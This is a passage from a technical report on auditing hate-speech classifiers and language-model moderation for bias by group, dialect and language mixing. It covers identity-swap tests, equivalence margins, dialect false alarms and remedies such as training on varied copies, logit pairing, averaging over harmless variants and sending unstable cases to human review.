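| DeepSeek | 4.4 points | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM | 1.6 points | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| MiniMax | 0.6 points | −0.1 to 1.5 |

Hy4 and DeepSeek therefore missed hateful statements about women clearly more often than the same statements about other groups. Hy4 also had an excess miss rate of 2.9 points for immigrants.

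False positives gave a different result. Without matching, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves in a friendly or defiant way. HateCheck contains such sentences only for some groups. On the 96 matched templates, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8), a difference of three or four sentences.

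Most of the false-positive gap therefore came from comparing groups on different sentences. The errors are still real, and a person whose friendly use of a reclaimed slur is removed from a site has reason to complain. But the unmatched rates don't show that GLM is much more likely to wrongly flag an ordinary sentence about Black people than the same sentence about Muslims.

Seven groups, four models and two kinds of error give 56 estimates of excess error, and about three of their intervals would exclude zero by chance. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that only the gaps for women in Hy4 and DeepSeek would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 56 tests.

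### How firm the gap for women is

A real group effect should appear in many templates. Hy4 missed 32 statements about women, which came from 13 of HateCheck's test types. Eight openly expressed negative feeling, four contained profanity, three described women in negative terms, and another nine used altered spellings.

Some of the altered sentences repeat a statement that Hy4 had already missed when it was spelled normally, so the 325 templates aren't fully independent. The intervals assume independence, so they are too narrow. If the templates held only as much information as half as many independent ones, Hy4's gap would still be clear. DeepSeek's would be significant on its own but not after correcting for 56 tests.

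Wang and Song ran the models at temperature 0 but don't report a second run of the same sentences, so we don't know how often decisions would change on a re-run. Random flips are unlikely to explain the two large gaps, because they should affect all the groups about equally, and the intervals already include variation that is independent from one sentence to the next. They matter more for other results, such as the 10.5% of hateful templates in Hy4 that got different decisions for different groups. Without repeat runs, nobody can tell how much of that figure comes from random flips. Each template has seven versions, and a flip in one can be enough to make the decisions differ, so even a low flip rate could account for a noticeable part of the 10.5%.

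Changing the group named in a template can also change what the rest of the sentence implies. In "I really am just going to murder that woman," the speaker may be threatening one person without hostility to women in general, because English speakers use "woman" for almost any adult female. A speaker who says "that trans person" instead mentions a characteristic they could have left out, which suggests that it is part of the motive. Kohankhaki and colleagues raised the same problem of markedness with phrases like "a White CEO".

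Markedness can't explain every miss, because Hy4 also classified "Women are just so sickening" as non-hateful, and that sentence is plainly about the group. HateCheck's validators judged the sentences about women hateful as well. An auditor could get better evidence by adding "men" as an eighth group. If a model also misses hostile statements about men, it may treat any statement about gender as personal, but if it detects them, the problem is specific to women.

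Wang and Song see a shift in what the models count as hate speech. They asked each model for a brief reason with every label. Hy4 missed 30 templates when the target was women. In 22 of them, its reason described the statement as personal or as not targeting a group, while its reason for the same sentence about another group mentioned that group's protected status. For example, Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual.

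These reasons are weaker evidence than the labels. Once a model has labelled a sentence non-hateful, its reason has to fit that label, and denying that the sentence targets a group is an obvious choice. Hy4 gave the same kinds of reason for 60% of its misses about immigrants, not much below the 73% for women, so they may be typical of its misses in general rather than specific to women.

The researchers also added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. For immigrants, Hy4's gap grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 cited that omission when it stopped flagging 13 statements. Those decisions are errors under HateCheck's labels,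 although the model was arguably following the definition in its prompt. An auditor should check that the prompt and the test labels use the same policy before calling such a gap a bias.

HateCheck has essentially one term for each group, so the study can't show whether "females" or "girls" would produce the same gap as "women". When Röttger and colleagues introduced HateCheck, they found that trained BERT classifiers also missed more hate aimed at women. Finding the gap in a different kind of model makes it less likely to be a quirk of one system, but both studies used the same sentences.

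### Explicit labels and names

A text can mention a group outright ("a Black woman") or hint at it with a name ("Lakisha Washington"), and models may react differently to the two. Developers train many language models to be careful about race and sex, and an explicit label could trigger that caution where a name would not.

Young and Matthews tested both versions of the same cases. When the prompt stated the patient's race, 15 of 17 model configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients', by a median of 0.03 points on a 0-to-10 scale. When only names indicated race, 12 of 17 did, by a median of 0.02 points. Six differences were significant after correction for the seven comparisons within a model and setting, and all six came from explicit labels and favoured Black patients. The researchers think training models to respond carefully to race could be the cause, but they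 didn't test this.

The researchers had expected names to reveal a bias against Black and Hispanic patients that labels would hide, but they found no sign of it. The two versions weren't fully separate, though, because pronouns still revealed the patient's sex in the version with names on the larger set of cases. Nobody had checked which race the models associated with each name, either.

The cue mattered more in the same researchers' emergency-room study, where Gemini 3 Flash's output changed with the patient's gender only when the first name changed too. Tonneau and colleagues compared cues across 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group can lead to different conclusions about both the size and the direction of a bias.

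The same applies when an edit signals the writer's group rather than the group the text is about. In *Who Speaks Matters* (2024), researchers added explicit or implicit markers of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and counted how often four language models changed their hate-speech labels. The share of labels that changed depended on the kind of marker, the ethnicity and the size of the model. An implicit marker such as dialect can change much more of a sentence than an explicit mention of ethnicity does, so each kind of marker needs a control edit that changes a similar amount of text.

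If group labels and names give different results, an auditor deciding whether to use a classifier should rely on the version that resembles the texts it will process, rather than average the two. Medical notes and job applications usually contain names, while forum arguments are more likely to contain group labels.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

In an equivalence test, the auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference between the groups, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval is between minus the margin and plus the margin, the two groups are equivalent within that margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one in each direction, to rule out a difference beyond the margin.

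Suppose an auditor tests a toxicity classifier with an equivalence margin of one percentage point. The auditor swaps the group mentioned in 2,000 comments, and 30 decisions flip to toxic and 26 to non-toxic. The net difference is 4/2,000, or 0.2 points. Its standard error is about √(30 + 26) / 2,000, or 0.37 points, so the 90% interval is 0.2 ± 1.645 × 0.37, from −0.4 to 0.8 points. The whole interval is within the margin, so the auditor can claim equivalence. With only 500 comments, eight flips to toxic and seven to non-toxic would give the same net difference but an interval from −1.1 to 1.5 points. The auditor couldn't claim equivalence from that result, although neither difference is statistically significant.

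An auditor has to base the margin on the consequences of a mistake. On a site with a million comments a month about a group, one percentage point amounts to 10,000 decisions a month. The auditor also has to choose the margin before seeing the interval, because anyone who has seen the interval can always pick a margin wide enough to contain it.

Young and Matthews used a margin of one point for pain ratings, half of the roughly two-point change that clinicians consider important. Because that figure comes from changes within individual patients with chronic pain, they also tried stricter margins. For opioid decisions, the main margin was 10 percentage points. The table shows how many of the 238 comparisons for each outcome met the margins, using 50 cases written by a clinician:

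| Outcome | Main margin | Stricter margin | Margin needed to cover all 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 238 within 1 point | 237 within 0.25 points | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 229 within 10 percentage points | 170 within 5 | 16.3 percentage points |
| High dose | 222 within 10 percentage points | 118 within 5 | 15.7 percentage points |

This is good evidence that the models' pain ratings hardly depended on race or sex in these cases. The evidence on opioids is much less precise, since differences of 10 percentage points or more remain possible for some models and groups. For the six cases the researchers wrote themselves, the data couldn't rule out differences of about 20 points.

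None of the study's 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for all of them. That alone gave little indication of how large a difference could remain, but the researchers also reported re-run floors beside the flip rates. For example, with only names indicating identity, Ministral 3 14B changed its decision about strong opioids in 16.0% of pairs when only the seed differed (the re-run floor) and in 18.9% when the patient differed too (the flip rate).

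A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning off, rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than White men's when the prompt stated their race (p = 0.011 after correction within that setting). The difference is probably real for these cases but within the quarter-point equivalence margin.

Equivalence also means little if the answers couldn't have varied. In a pilot, the case descriptions included the patient's own pain rating, and two of four models copied it every time. The test would have found perfect equality between groups for those two models, though neither had assessed anyone's pain. In the main study, Llama 3.2 3B gave each of the six cases one fixed rating, and nine of the 17 configurations offered White men an opioid in at least 95% of answers, which left little room to offer anyone else more. Templates that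 are all obviously harmless would cause the same problem in a toxicity audit. An auditor should therefore show that the scores or decisions vary between texts before reporting equivalence between groups.

A result also applies only to the set-up the researchers tested. Gemma 3 12B recommended a high dose about 25 percentage points more often when a commercial service ran it at higher numerical precision than when the researchers ran a compressed copy themselves. The software and prompt format also differed, so precision may not be the cause. The gap between groups didn't change significantly, but an auditor can't assume the same of every model.

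### Large audits of moderation services

Two large audits found that commercial systems rely on group terms when they look for hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, in 2024. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems, including general language models, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The table shows which checks they describe, alongside those of Wang and Song:

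| Check | Hartmann and colleagues | Fasching and Lelkes | Wang and Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several terms per group | For some groups | Yes, but with slurs among them | No |
| Same sentences for each group | Yes, in the artificial templates | Yes | Yes |
| Direction of the difference | Yes | Yes, as average scores | Yes |
| Labels compared with names | No | No | No |
| Matched control edit | No | No | No |
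| Re-run floor | No, but they repeated the tests months later | No | No |
| Equivalence margin | No | No | No |

Hartmann and colleagues' finding about the word "gay" is well supported even without the missing checks. Terms for LGBTQ people raised scores in every service and in both sets of test sentences, and random instability wouldn't consistently move scores in one direction. Unfamiliarity is also an unlikely cause, because "gay" is a common word and had a much larger effect than "LGBTQ+".

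Their smaller differences are harder to interpret. In the artificial templates, five of the seven groups had only one term, so a small gap for "black" or "female" could come from that word rather than the group. Some swaps also changed more than the group. "Latino" became "white man", which adds a word and a gender, and "arabic" became "christian", which replaces a language or culture with a religion. The researchers found OpenAI's service the least biased overall, but without a margin defining negligible bias, that ranking doesn't show that its remaining bias is negligible.

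Unmatched texts and identity swaps gave conflicting results for Google's service. In one dataset of 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic texts about Jewish people, the service flagged 385 of the 400. It also flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, but replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" didn't reduce the scores by much. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that other words in the texts caused the high scores.

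The scoring may also have contributed. Google's service returns separate scores for topics such as "Religion & belief" and "Health", and the researchers used the highest score among the categories they considered relevant. If these included a religious topic, any text about Muslims could score high, and so would its Christian version. The swap test would then correctly show little difference between the two religions, while the unmatched rates would make the service look biased against Muslims.

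The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision by replacing it with "[MASK]" and measuring the change in score. Group terms were often among the largest contributors to false positives, which supports the finding that services rely on them. But "[MASK]" is an unusual string for services built for ordinary comments, so some of the change may come from the placeholder.

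Fasching and Lelkes used the same 7,668 hateful sentences for every group, so unequal test items can't explain differences in the scores. The average hate scores across the systems were 0.82 for sentences about sexual orientation, 0.79 for race and 0.56 for level of education. But their list of groups mixes neutral terms with slurs. A sentence with a homophobic slur should probably score higher than the same sentence about college graduates, so the averages don't show how the systems treat neutral mentions of each group.

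Their harmless sentences give clearer evidence that some systems react to the group term itself. Mistral's moderation service scored positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.02 to 0.03. Mistral's average for positive sentences without slurs was around 0.1. A difference covering almost the whole scale is convincing without a control edit. However, it shows a reaction to hateful organisations and doesn't establish that the service treats marginalised groups the same way.

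The researchers also report that language models use different thresholds for different groups. They fitted a curve to each model's scores and labels to find the score at which the label changes. For some slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence, so their estimated thresholds were close to zero. With so few unflagged sentences, these estimates are imprecise. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its results for those terms come from an incomplete sample.

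Their main conclusion, that the choice of system changes the outcome for the same text, depends least on the missing checks because it compares systems, not groups. Even so, a gap between two systems' scores doesn't show whether their decisions differ, because systems can flag texts at different scores. OpenAI's service appeared to flag texts from a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's from about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a text that both scored at 0.5.

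Lelkes says in *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the Annenberg School for Communication's summary of the study, that the inconsistencies leave some communities "far more vulnerable to online hate than others". The experiment doesn't establish this, because how much hate reaches a community also depends on which system a site uses, where it sets the threshold and what people there write. Fasching notes in the same summary that the large platforms don't disclose which models they use.

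## Making decisions steadier, and what that does to people who write differently

Dialect, spelling, punctuation habits and the mixing of languages differ between regions, generations and ethnic groups. So the flips this report has counted as noise, where case, punctuation or spelling changed but the meaning didn't, may affect some groups more than others. If a classifier gives higher toxicity scores to one group's way of writing, it treats those writers worse than others, even when no text names a group.

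Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, show how such differences can affect a model through its tokenizer, which may keep "doing" as one token but split "doin" into "do" and "in". They trained small BERT models from scratch and tested them on four tasks where dialect shouldn't affect the correct class, such as spotting duplicate questions. With the best tokenizer, the average score was 81.7 on the original texts, 79.7 after software rewrote them in dialects of English, and 68.4 after software added typos. Some of the dialect rewrites were slight ("How do I hire me an ethical hacker?"), so real dialect may lower scores more.

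### The group a text mentions and the group of its writer

An identity swap changes which group a text mentions, but not who seems to have written it. Anyone can write "My neighbour is Black", and a Black writer can complain about a late bus without mentioning race. An audit that only swaps group terms therefore can't detect bias against writers from a particular group.

A text can also state its writer's group or only hint at it through dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text mentioned race, but negative ones when only the dialect implied it. Good results with explicit labels are therefore weak evidence about how a model treats dialect.

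The correct class for a post containing a reclaimed slur can depend on who wrote it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Annotators from the communities the slurs target had judged whether each use was friendly or derogatory, assuming its author belonged to the group. No system reliably agreed with the annotators, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

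Some of these disagreements may come from the policy rather than the model. Three of the moderation systems had no way to mark a slur as reclaimed, so the researchers counted any harmful verdict as "derogatory". One of the three follows a policy that names racial slurs, so it may have flagged some friendly uses.

### Dialect and false alarms

The best-known evidence on dialect is a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). In that study, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when their writers identified as African American. Annotators labelled a tweet offensive less often when they were told its likely dialect. Some of the bias was therefore already in the labels, and a classifier that matches such labels perfectly can still be unfair.

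Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They compared the classifiers' labels for tweets by people whose language resembled that of mostly Black areas with those for tweets by people whose language resembled that of mostly white areas. One classifier labeled 17.3% of the first group's tweets and 6.5% of the second group's as offensive. Another labeled 17.8% of the first group's and 8.0% of the second group's as abusive.

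These rates measure how often the classifiers flagged tweets, not how often they were wrong, and the two sets of tweets differed in content. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same keyword, most of the gaps shrank but didn't disappear. Dialect is only a proxy for race, since many African Americans don't use the dialect and some other people do. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) estimates dialect using a method from the same earlier research, so a flaw in that method could affect both studies.

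Newer studies find similar gaps. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) reports that the classifier toxic-bert scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as text in standard American English.

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion classifiers on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of them with many features of African American English. Only African American annotators who spoke the dialect decided the correct labels for that half. SpanEmo, a popular trained classifier, had a false-positive rate for anger of 60% on the dialect half and 25% on the rest. The rate for GPT-based models was also more than twice as high on the dialect half.

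The study had only three annotators who spoke the dialect, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014. The models reacted more strongly than these annotators did to dialect features that involve profanity, so much of the gap may come from vocabulary. Lower-casing a test set or adding commas to it wouldn't reveal this.

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) prompted three language models to rate the toxicity of text in 60 language varieties, most of it generated by software. It reports an average "dialectal consistency" of 96%, a measure that compares a model's accuracy on a standard variety with its accuracy on dialects. But this measure doesn't count flips or show their direction, and the models agreed with human labels only 49% of the time.

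In *PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026), three language models rated how appropriate it was to share certain information in an educational setting. Typos and dialect rewrites made the ratings more restrictive, while grammar rewrites had little effect.

How developers train language models could contribute to such results. Many use reward models, which score possible answers so that the language model learns to produce the ones people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often for African American Language than for mainstream English. Lacalamita cites a study in which training on human preferences widened the gap between US English and other varieties from about 1% to as much as 17.1%.

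### The same posts in English and in a mix of Tamil and English

Many people mix languages within a sentence. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (June 2026), Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan measured how this affects moderation. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on English hate-speech data. The system allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to human review.

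The researchers then compared 3,017 English texts with versions that software had rewritten in a mix of Tamil and English, and with versions in Tamil alone. For example, "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim" became "Muslim aga iruppathil entha problem-um illa", and the system flagged the mixed version instead of sending it to review.

| | English | Tamil-English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
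| Action differs from the English version | – | 26.5% | 55.7% |
| Sent to human review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Hateful posts wrongly allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

The system was more likely to flag texts when they were mixed. It missed less hate in them, so the change wasn't simply a failure to process the text. But of the harmless posts it had allowed in English, it sent 34% to review when they were mixed.

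The 26.5% can't all be attributed to language mixing, because rewriting a post in two languages changes most of its tokens and the researchers didn't include a control edit of the same size, such as a thorough English paraphrase. They also discarded about a quarter of the generated texts as faulty, and real people may mix languages differently. The result also depends on the classifier. With MetaHateBERT, the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged rose from 2.9% to 43.6%.

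### Lower-casing and training on varied copies

The simplest remedy is normalisation, which converts every text to one standard form, such as lower case. Converting to lower case also removes any meaning the capitals carried.

Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan (2019), in *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition*, compared this with a second remedy. They kept the original training sentences and added a copy of each in lower case and another in capitals, with the same labels. Their models had to find the names of people, places and organisations, and the table shows one model's F1 scores from 0 to 100:

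| Method | Ordinary text | All lower case | All capitals | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90.8 | 0.4 | 52.3 | 18.1 |
| Lower-case everything | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 20.3 |
| Train on case-varied copies | 90.4 | 85.3 | 83.8 | 21.2 |

Lower-casing reduced the score on ordinary text by 5.1 points, while training on copies reduced it by only 0.4. The model trained on copies recognised the place name in "Someone come with me to Raging Waters on Monday", but the lower-cased model missed it. Recognising names depends on capitals much more than detecting toxicity does, so the loss would probably be smaller in a toxicity classifier. UniCase also keeps the information about capitals, by storing each word's case separately.

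Training on copies triples the size of the training set and requires access to the model. It also assumes that every copy deserves the original label, which is wrong if the policy treats shouting in capitals as abuse. If annotators wrongly labelled a dialect comment as toxic, the training set now contains that mistake three times.

An operator could also have a language model rewrite dialect as standard English before classification. But Haq and Saldías cite research in which language models often distorted the sentiment of African American Language, so the rewriting could add errors for the people it was supposed to help.

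Another older approach trains the classifier to detect abuse while discouraging it from using signals of dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) reports that this substantially reduced false positives on African American English, with little loss in detecting hate speech.

### Three ways to make a classifier ignore group terms

Garg and colleagues tested three remedies for their toxicity classifier's reaction to group terms:

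- Blindness replaces every listed term with the same special token.
- Augmentation adds training comments with the group term swapped and the label unchanged.
- Logit pairing penalises the classifier during training if a swap changes its output.

In logit pairing, training minimises

ordinary loss + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

where g is the log-odds of "toxic", x is a comment, x′ is the same comment with another group term, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An operator could pair a comment with its lower-cased copy in the same way, though the researchers tested only group terms.

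The table shows the average change in score after a swap, for terms used in the remedy and for new terms. The last two columns show the average difference between groups in the share of toxic comments caught and the share of non-toxic comments left alone.

| Method | Change, listed terms | Change, new terms | Group gap, toxic comments | Group gap, non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
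| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

Blindness and strong logit pairing made the classifier almost perfectly steady on the listed terms. They also halved the group gap on non-toxic comments but widened it on toxic ones. Blindness had almost no effect on terms missing from its list. Overall performance barely changed with any method, so checking it alone would have missed these effects.

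A steady classifier can still be wrong. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" had scored 0.98 and 0.02, but with blindness both scored 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now passes the swap test on this pair by calling both harmless sentences toxic. Logit pairing did much better, giving both a score of 0.14. With blindness, "Some people are Christian" scored only 0.16 because "Christian" wasn't on the list, while the same sentence about Muslims scored 0.61.

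Some toxic comments are toxic only because of the group they name. Among toxic comments that contained group terms, the classifier trained with strong logit pairing missed 83 that the original classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that changing the group term would have changed the correct class for 27 of the 83.

### Averaging over harmless variants

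An operator who can't retrain the model can classify several harmless variants of each text and average the scores, or take a majority vote if the model returns only labels. Voting over re-runs of the same text is similar, and in FairMedAgent it lowered the re-run floor but didn't remove it.

In a constructed example with a threshold of 0.5, one person writes "Nobody asked you, man." and another writes "Ain't nobody asked you, man.", a form common in African American English.

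| Variant | "Nobody asked you, man." | "Ain't nobody asked you, man." |
|---|---|---|
| As typed | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| All lower case | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| No final full stop | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| No comma | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| One doubled space | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.494 | 0.534 |

The classifier labels both comments toxic as typed. After averaging, it labels the first non-toxic and the second still toxic. A majority vote gives the same results, by three votes to two and by five to none. The classifier adds 0.04 to the score of every variant of the dialect version, so averaging over commas and capitals can't remove it.

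Averaging makes the unequal treatment worse in this example. If people used the five forms equally often, the original classifier would call the standard version toxic 40% of the time and the dialect version 100% of the time. If the system always averages the same five forms, the rates are 0% and 100%. The gap was smaller without averaging because some forms led the classifier to call the standard version toxic too.

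Averaging also helps least with the texts closest to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores of a text's variants follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average of five random variants has a standard deviation of 0.02/√5, or about 0.009. If the text's scores centre on 0.47, two decisions based on single variants differ 12% of the time, and two based on averages differ about 0.1% of the time. If they centre on 0.494, averaging only reduces the disagreement from 47% to 38%. Averaging five variants requires running the classifier five times per text.

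### Editing out a known feature

To remove the extra 0.04 in the example, a system would have to average over dialect itself. If it wrote each comment in both dialects and averaged the two scores in the "as typed" row, both writers would get 0.54, so the system would treat them equally but remove both comments.

Matton, Picard and colleagues tested this idea with gender in October 2026, in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. Six language models classified people as attorneys or paralegals from their biographies. Claude Opus edited the biographies to change each person's gender, and the researchers averaged each model's predictions for the male and female versions.

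Without any extra training, the models' average AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.792. AUROC is the probability that a random biography from one occupation gets a higher score for that occupation than a random biography from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Removing only the references to gender gave 0.785.

The gains were much larger for models deliberately trained on data in which gender almost always matched occupation. On test data with the opposite pattern, these models scored 0.271, worse than guessing. A version of the method that selects weights for the edits raised this to 0.930, close to the 0.938 of models trained on balanced data. An ordinary classifier with a weaker bias has less room to improve.

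This remedy works only for a feature the operator already knows about, and it needs an editor that changes that feature and nothing else. Gender in a biography is fairly easy to edit, but dialect is much harder because it affects vocabulary, grammar and tone together. Each text also needs extra model calls. The method can rank texts well and still shift their scores, so the operator may have to choose a new threshold.

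### Sending unstable cases to people

A system can also leave unstable decisions to human reviewers. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues compared the action for each mixed post with the action for its English version and sent the post to review if the two actions differed. This reduced the rate of wrongly flagged harmless posts from 10.4% to 4.6% and the rate of wrongly allowed hateful posts from 1.1% to 0.3%, but reviewers had to look at 35.5% of the mixed posts instead of 29.7%.

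A simpler rule sends a post to review whenever the classifier is less than 96.5% confident. It wrongly flagged only 3.2% of the harmless mixed posts but sent 41.7% of all mixed posts to review.

The comparison rule needs two versions of every post, but a live system has only the one the user wrote. It would have to produce the other by translation, and the researchers didn't measure the cost or errors of that step. Extra review also delays posts. A site that kept its ordinary rule for English posts and used the comparison rule for mixed ones would review 13.8% of the English posts and 35.5% of the mixed ones. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues warn that the burden may fall more often on people who mix languages, but they didn't measure whether it does. An operator who uses review as a remedy should therefore report review rates and waiting times by language and dialect.

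### Why the audit has to start again

A useless classifier can easily have a low flip rate. In the Tamil-English study, HateBERT sent every post to review in both versions, so its flip rate was zero. A classifier that flagged every post containing a reclaimed slur would be just as steady, but it would silence people who use the word among friends.

Reporting only false positives can also mislead. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online-safety company, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. They found that a language a system handles poorly can look the most fairly treated by this measure. A system that recognises almost no abuse in a language will rarely flag harmless posts in it, but it also leaves that language's speakers unprotected. Lowering a classifier's sensitivity to reduce false positives for dialect speakers can have the same effect.

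After any remedy, the auditor should measure both kinds of error again, using group terms and edits that the remedy didn't use. The sample should include texts that people actually wrote in the relevant dialects and language mixes, labeled by people who know those ways of writing. The auditor should also check the threshold, since the remedy may have moved all the scores.

The auditor also has to repeat the test for group differences, because a steadier classifier can reveal a bias that noise had hidden. Suppose an identity swap flips 160 of 2,000 decisions, 90 towards toxic and 70 towards non-toxic. McNemar's test gives 20²/160 = 2.5, or p = 0.11, so the difference could easily be chance. A remedy then reduces the flips to 30 towards toxic and 10 towards non-toxic. The net difference is still one percentage point, but the test now gives 20²/40 = 10, or p = 0.002.
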